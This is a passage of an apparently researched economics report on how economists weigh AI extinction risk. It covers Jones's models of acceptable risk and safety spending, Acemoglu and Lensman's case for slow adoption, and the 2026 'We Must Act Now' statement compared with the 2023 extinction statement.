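Here c is consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and γ is the curvature. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. The constant ū represents the value of being alive, relative to being dead, which counts as zero. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

| Consumption | Utility at curvature 1 | Utility at curvature 2 |
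|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

At a curvature of 2, infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so there is little reason to risk everything for it. The best choices with a 1% yearly risk differ accordingly:

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
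|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Rich and poor people would also disagree about how fast to develop AI, even if they agreed about the danger. At a curvature of 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for someone with half that consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice that consumption.

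Economists commonly assume that the utility function has a curvature above 1. Jones finds a curvature of 1 or below unappealing, because it implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

### The cut-off for a single gamble

In a second version of the model, the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year forever. The cut-off is the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

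At a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Each future year counts about 2% less than the one before, half because of discounting (giving less weight to the future) and half because some people will have died. Adding up all future years gives:

- **Without AI:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- **With AI, if everyone survives:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

The cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. A singularity that delivered infinite consumption immediately would raise the second total only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

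AI could also cure diseases. If it halved the death rate, life expectancy would double to 200 years and the total would rise to 458.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the cut-off so much because they offset the danger directly. A person who would otherwise die of cancer may accept some risk of dying from AI, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. At a curvature of 2, halving the death rate would give a cut-off of about 26% even without extra growth.

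The strongest argument in Charles Jones's paper for taking large risks with advanced AI is that it could halve the death rate. But Jones assumes this halving, and clinical trials would slow any such gain.

### Discounting and the option to wait

Caring more about the future can make society willing to accept either far less extinction risk from AI or far more. Jones lowers the annual discount rate that applies without AI from 2% to 0.55%. At a curvature of 2, the highest extinction risk that society would accept in exchange for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

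The 91% figure results partly from how the model treats population. The birth rate stays the same when the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever, and the future with AI counts about eleven times as much as the future without it. Jones also tries a simpler case with a fixed number of births and no discounting. In that case, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

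Both results assume that society must adopt AI now or never, so a high cut-off is a poor argument for adopting it quickly. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. Suppose the curvature is 2, AI would bring both 10% growth and longer lives, and the risk today is 10%. His formulas then imply that waiting ten years is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 5%. If AI would bring faster growth but not longer lives, waiting ten years is worthwhile even to eliminate a risk of 1.6%.

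The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs.

### What a 1% risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI companies will go ahead and asks how much the United States should pay to make the result safer. The basic calculation is short:

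1. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules.
2. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
3. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's income.
4. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, the sum comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

The calculation counts only people alive today and gives no weight to future generations.

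The $10 million figure comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks. For example, they would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Few people could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, so the figure becomes less reliable as the risk grows.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans limited economic activity to avoid the virus, and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 as a result. He accepts that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount, so the comparison is better evidence of what people will give up than of what they should.

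### How well the spending works

The short calculation would justify spending the full amount only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones adds a formula for how spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and comes at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

| Assumption | Best spending according to Jones, share of GDP per year |
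|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for these inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

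These percentages, from a March 2025 draft, look much too high. The model appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

With all ten years of costs included and the other baseline values unchanged, no spending is worthwhile until the risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion that the country should spend heavily can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline of 1%.

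The case for safety spending could also survive at a 1% risk if the first money spent worked better than Jones assumes. In slides from May 2026, he says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years, that would cost about $3,000 per American. It would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. Nobody has measured whether safety research can do that, but it is a far easier test to meet than the one for spending 8% of GDP.

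### Actual spending

Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, about two-fifths of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

Estimates of actual safety spending are far smaller. A forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), summarises Jones's range as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. It claims that spending should be more than three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, higher, which implies current spending below $290 million a year if the target is the bottom of that range. The total depends on what counts as safety, since AI companies also pay for testing and monitoring that make their products more reliable. But even ten times that amount would be only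 about 3% of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify.

The gap exists partly because AI companies bear only a small part of the risk they create. Jones compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down falls behind its rivals, who may build the same dangerous system anyway. He suggests a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research.

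### Adopting AI slowly in order to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, the new technology does damage in every industry using it, and some of those industries can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

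Waiting is useful because time without a disaster is evidence of safety. The example in the paper starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. Of 100 possible futures, 20 contain a disaster. After 20 years, the disaster would have happened in about 13 of those, leaving 7 dangerous futures and 80 safe ones. The chance of a disaster therefore falls to about 8% if nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, and to about 3% if nothing has gone wrong after 40.

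Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output and that half of the industries couldn't switch back. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly in this case because its potential for damage grows with its abilities. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

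In Jones's model, the case for caution depends heavily on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same, and they still find that adoption should be slow. Their result requires only that damage is hard to undo and that there is a chance to learn about it in time, so it holds even if people are not averse to risk.

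Companies would adopt the technology too fast because they pay for only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and terrible for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could correct both problems. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until it has a better record.

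Caution has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability. Society may also learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns just as fast when few industries use AI. They accept that learning through use would change the result and might justify early experiments in a few industries.

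The argument is also weaker for extinction than for the harms they mostly discuss, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. Their 20% figure is double a survey estimate of existential risk, to allow for these lesser disasters. In their model, a disaster that strikes while few industries use the technology does limited damage and the country learns from it, but nobody could learn from extinction. Slower adoption by hospitals and banks also would not prevent a disaster caused by a system inside an AI company's laboratory, although it might reduce the money available to build such a system.

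### How likely extinction must be to rank high

Valuing a life at $10 million makes it possible to compare extinction with ordinary economic losses. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, by the more recent figure in Jones's 2025 paper, and a typical adult has about 40 years left. That comes to $2.24 million of future consumption, so the $10 million value is about four and a half times what that adult will consume.

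| Chance of extinction | Value of avoiding it, per American | Equivalent cut in consumption for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.045% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.45% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 4.5% |
| 5% | $500,000 | 22% |

Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by about 1% over a decade. Permanently losing all of that gain would be about as bad as a 0.2% chance of extinction. If an economist expects much larger gains, disappointing productivity would be a greater loss, and extinction would have to be more likely to rank above it.

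The invented comparison between displacement and catastrophe treated extinction as a loss of 100% of income. The expected loss from displacement was 2.5%, after allowing for how unevenly it fell, so extinction ranked higher only if its probability exceeded 2.5%. With the same conversion, extinction would count as a loss of about 450% and rank higher once its probability exceeded roughly 0.6%.

Standard economic methods can place extinction among the largest risks of advanced AI, even at probabilities that many AI researchers would consider low. Discounting future generations heavily doesn't change this ranking, because Jones's calculation already leaves them out. Nor do doubts about whether safety spending works, since a risk can be very large even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

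An economist who accepts these values and still ranks extinction last must either think its probability is well below 1% or have left it out of the comparison. The arguments against an AI takeover only partly support such a low probability, because Jones also worries about people using AI to design a lethal virus.

Gaps in the growth models and polls suggest that economists leave the risk out, and a remark by Jones is some further evidence. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he called catastrophic risk a topic "that we talk less about".

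## The July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a large group of prominent economists publicly accepted that AI might transform the economy within a decade. Their statement, "We Must Act Now", lists job displacement as a danger but does not mention extinction or loss of control. It is the closest economists have come to a collective position on AI's risks. But the organisers needed a text that people with very different views of AI could sign, so its omissions are hard to interpret.

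### The text and its organisers

The signers of the four-sentence, 88-word statement agree that AI "may become radically more powerful" over the next ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They give one example of a risk, large-scale job displacement, and one of a benefit, major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now by studying the economics of such AI and building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer it towards complementing people.

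According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson (the lab's director), Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek had already included safety risks in their research agenda, so they must have considered extinction before leaving it out of the statement. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to head Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026).

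Daron Acemoglu, one of the signers, wrote that he "had a hand in revising" the statement because he felt unable to sign the first version. The passage is quoted on Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, who guesses that Acemoglu's condition for signing was the phrase about steering AI to complement people. That is plausible, since Acemoglu has argued for this approach for over a decade, but he didn't specify which words he changed.

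### Who signed

The Stanford lab counted more than 200 signers at release, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the total was nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers range from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, and include people who have made economic policy, such as Jason Furman and Gita Gopinath. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, also names Joseph Stiglitz and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

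It is unclear how many of the signers are economists, because the lab's count combines economists with AI researchers. Nusca's *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (2026) and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* called all the signers economists, but the early signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI, together less than 8% of the original list.

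People who didn't sign may have refused, ignored the email or never received it. Smith refused, and so did Andrew McAfee of MIT, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, didn't sign either. Brad DeLong of Berkeley said nobody had asked him and that he might have agreed.

### The signers' separate comments

In the press release, Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". Agrawal thought AI could either raise living standards widely or severely concentrate wealth, depending on political choices. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, also stressed that the size and timing of the effects are uncertain. None of the six people quoted in the release mentioned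 extinction or AI escaping human control.

Acemoglu's signature attracted the most attention, because he had predicted only small gains from AI. He told Guggenheim that the progress of late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him, especially in coding. He still considered it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, but thought it could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years (10% of jobs in the United States is about 16 million).

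This may be a smaller change of mind than it sounds. In his 2024 estimate, Acemoglu assumed that within a decade AI would be profitable to use for tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. If his new 10% refers to the same thing, he has roughly doubled that figure. With his other inputs unchanged, the ten-year productivity gain would rise from 0.66% to about 1.4%, which is still modest. If he meant only the tasks AI will be technically able to do, 10% is lower than the 20% he assumed in 2024, although the older figure included tasks where AI merely helps. Either way, he can sign a warning about displacement without expecting an economic boom.

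Most of the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s June survey didn't expect fewer jobs overall either. Eight of the 16 expected AI to cause no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*.

### Objections to steering AI

Most of the critics objected to the statement's last sentence. In *This is something*, Henderson accepted the first two of the statement's three numbered points but thought "steer" sounded like government control. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and thought those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. According to Axios, Cochrane mocked the idea that policymakers must act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

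The economist Noah Smith gave the fullest version of this argument in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). He wrote that inventors can't tell whether businesses will use a technology to replace workers or to help them, and that James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, but their hiring and pay then boomed. Smith concluded that a panel of experts deciding which kinds of AI to encourage would be guessing. He also feared that the organisers would later publish specific proposals and that people would associate him with those proposals.

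Acemoglu replies that the industry has already chosen a direction. He described its focus on AGI as, in effect, "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work." Smith's argument works well against having officials pick individual research projects, but less well against broad incentives. A government that taxes wages more heavily than machines already encourages automation, and it could remove that incentive without predicting what anyone will invent.

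Writing as geekway in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee proposed his own version of the statement. He changed "may" to "is likely to" in the prediction of more powerful AI, put the gains in living standards before the risks, and cut the reference to job displacement. He also replaced the call to steer AI with a call for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". One reader answered that Congress had failed for more than a decade to deal with the harm social media does to children, so waiting for AI's harms to appear would mean doing nothing about them. Korinek had made a similar point in the press release, saying that waiting for certainty meant "arriving too late".

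The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to act before the damage is visible in national figures. Smith pointed out that employment rates among Americans in their early twenties and among recent graduates are about the same as before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson's own lab has also found "No Widespread Displacement".

### Objections to the rest of the text

DeLong, who republished Smith's post with comments, thought the comparison with the Industrial Revolution was misleading. He wrote that the change between 1775 and 1875 was not that large by later standards and stood out because it was the first of its kind. He also thought the disruption might take 30 years, as earlier waves have since 1870, but didn't rule out 10.

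If he is right, the most dramatic claim in the statement is weaker than it seems. If income per person doubled in that century, an economy could match this in 20 years with growth in income per person of 3.5% a year. That would be remarkable for a rich country but far from explosive. An economist who expects growth of only 3% or 4% from very capable AI could therefore sign in good faith.

Other critics thought the text was too easy to agree with. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it set no principle for governments to follow. He wanted companies to design AI specifically to augment workers. The political scientist David Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, called it "a request for research funding" that nearly any economist would support. He thought the real message was the list of famous names, which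 was meant to keep up excitement about AI between product launches.

Karpf is right that the factual claims are hard to reject, and even the critics mostly accepted them. But the call to steer AI was substantive enough that several economists refused to endorse it. There is also some evidence against the idea that the statement served as publicity for the industry. The Next Web reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been toning down their own warnings about jobs just days earlier.

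### From the statement to policy

The statement proposes no specific law, so it would be difficult to show that any later law resulted from it. House Democrats held a listening session on AI the day after the statement was released, mainly about jobs, energy and child safety. But many senior Democrats told Guggenheim privately that they saw no advantage in publishing a bill on the most advanced AI before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House.

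Platformer mentions several ideas already in circulation that might fit the statement: a public investment fund paid for by AI companies, which had support from both parties; wage insurance; moving assistance for people who lose their jobs; and incentives to hire younger workers. These would all cushion the technology's effects rather than steer it, which is closer to what McAfee wanted.

Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that better data was one of his highest priorities. Slok's work illustrates the need for it. A week before the statement came out, he compared five ways of measuring how exposed a job is to AI, including records of what people use chatbots for and ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the five measures differed most on the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.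 A government would need to determine which workers are exposed before it could help them.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

Three years earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures had signed the Center for AI Safety's much starker *Statement on AI Risk*.

| | 2023 statement | 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 words | 88 words |
| Risk it names | Extinction | Large-scale job displacement |
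| Comparison | Pandemics and nuclear war | The Industrial Revolution |
| Benefit it names | None | Major gains in living standards |
| Request | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Study AI's economics and steer AI towards complementing people |

Brynjolfsson is one of the few economists who stand out among the signers of the 2023 statement. In the first 200 or so names on the Center for AI Safety's list, only Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto is listed as a professor of economics. Gillian Hadfield, who has written about controlling AI, also appears. The list begins with the best-known people, so a Nobel laureate in economics would probably be near the top, and none is. This is reasonable evidence that preventing extinction from AI was not a prominent cause among leading economists in 2023. It doesn't show that they rejected the statement, because the centre may have approached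 mostly computer scientists.

The 2026 signatories include people with opposite views on extinction. Bengio was among the first to sign the 2023 statement, while LeCun, who has long dismissed such fears, did not sign it, as The Decoder noted at the time. LeCun would probably not have signed the 2026 text if it had mentioned extinction, and economists such as Cowen, who distrust the arguments for that risk, might also have declined. Leaving extinction out may therefore have been necessary to get so many signatures.

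Bengio's comment on the 2026 statement shows how much the risks people mention depend on the occasion. He called for democratic choices about AI so that market forces don't leave "most citizens behind", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). A reader who knew only that remark would conclude that he worried about inequality and not about extinction. Judging Brynjolfsson only by the 2023 text would similarly suggest that he didn't care about jobs, though he has studied technology and work for much of his career.

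### How much a signature reveals

Besides extinction, the 2026 text omits inequality, market power and the chance that AI disappoints. Economists usually treat these three as serious, so a risk's absence from the text doesn't mean they rank it low. Agrawal's comment about concentrated wealth shows that at least one organiser was worried about something the text doesn't name.

The wording also hides disagreement about probability. The signers say that AI "may" become far more powerful and that this "could" transform the economy. Someone who gives such a transformation a 5% chance can agree with that, and so can someone who gives it 90%, though the two would answer a poll very differently.

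A list of signatures also has no response rate, so nobody can tell whether the original 200 signers were most of the economists asked or a small minority. McAfee and Smith both describe a friend asking them to sign, so the original list depended partly on whom the organisers knew. The later growth to nearly 2,000 signatures is even less informative about leading economists, since Henderson noticed students among the signers.

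The statement shows that economists who otherwise disagree about AI, including some who had played down displacement, accepted it as an example of a serious AI risk. This is good evidence of which danger economists are most willing to discuss together in public, but we can infer little from it about which danger they think would be worst.

Smith, who refused to sign, came closer to giving a ranking than the signers did. He thinks that AI poses "a very severe security threat" that requires action, but that the best economic policy may be to do nothing.
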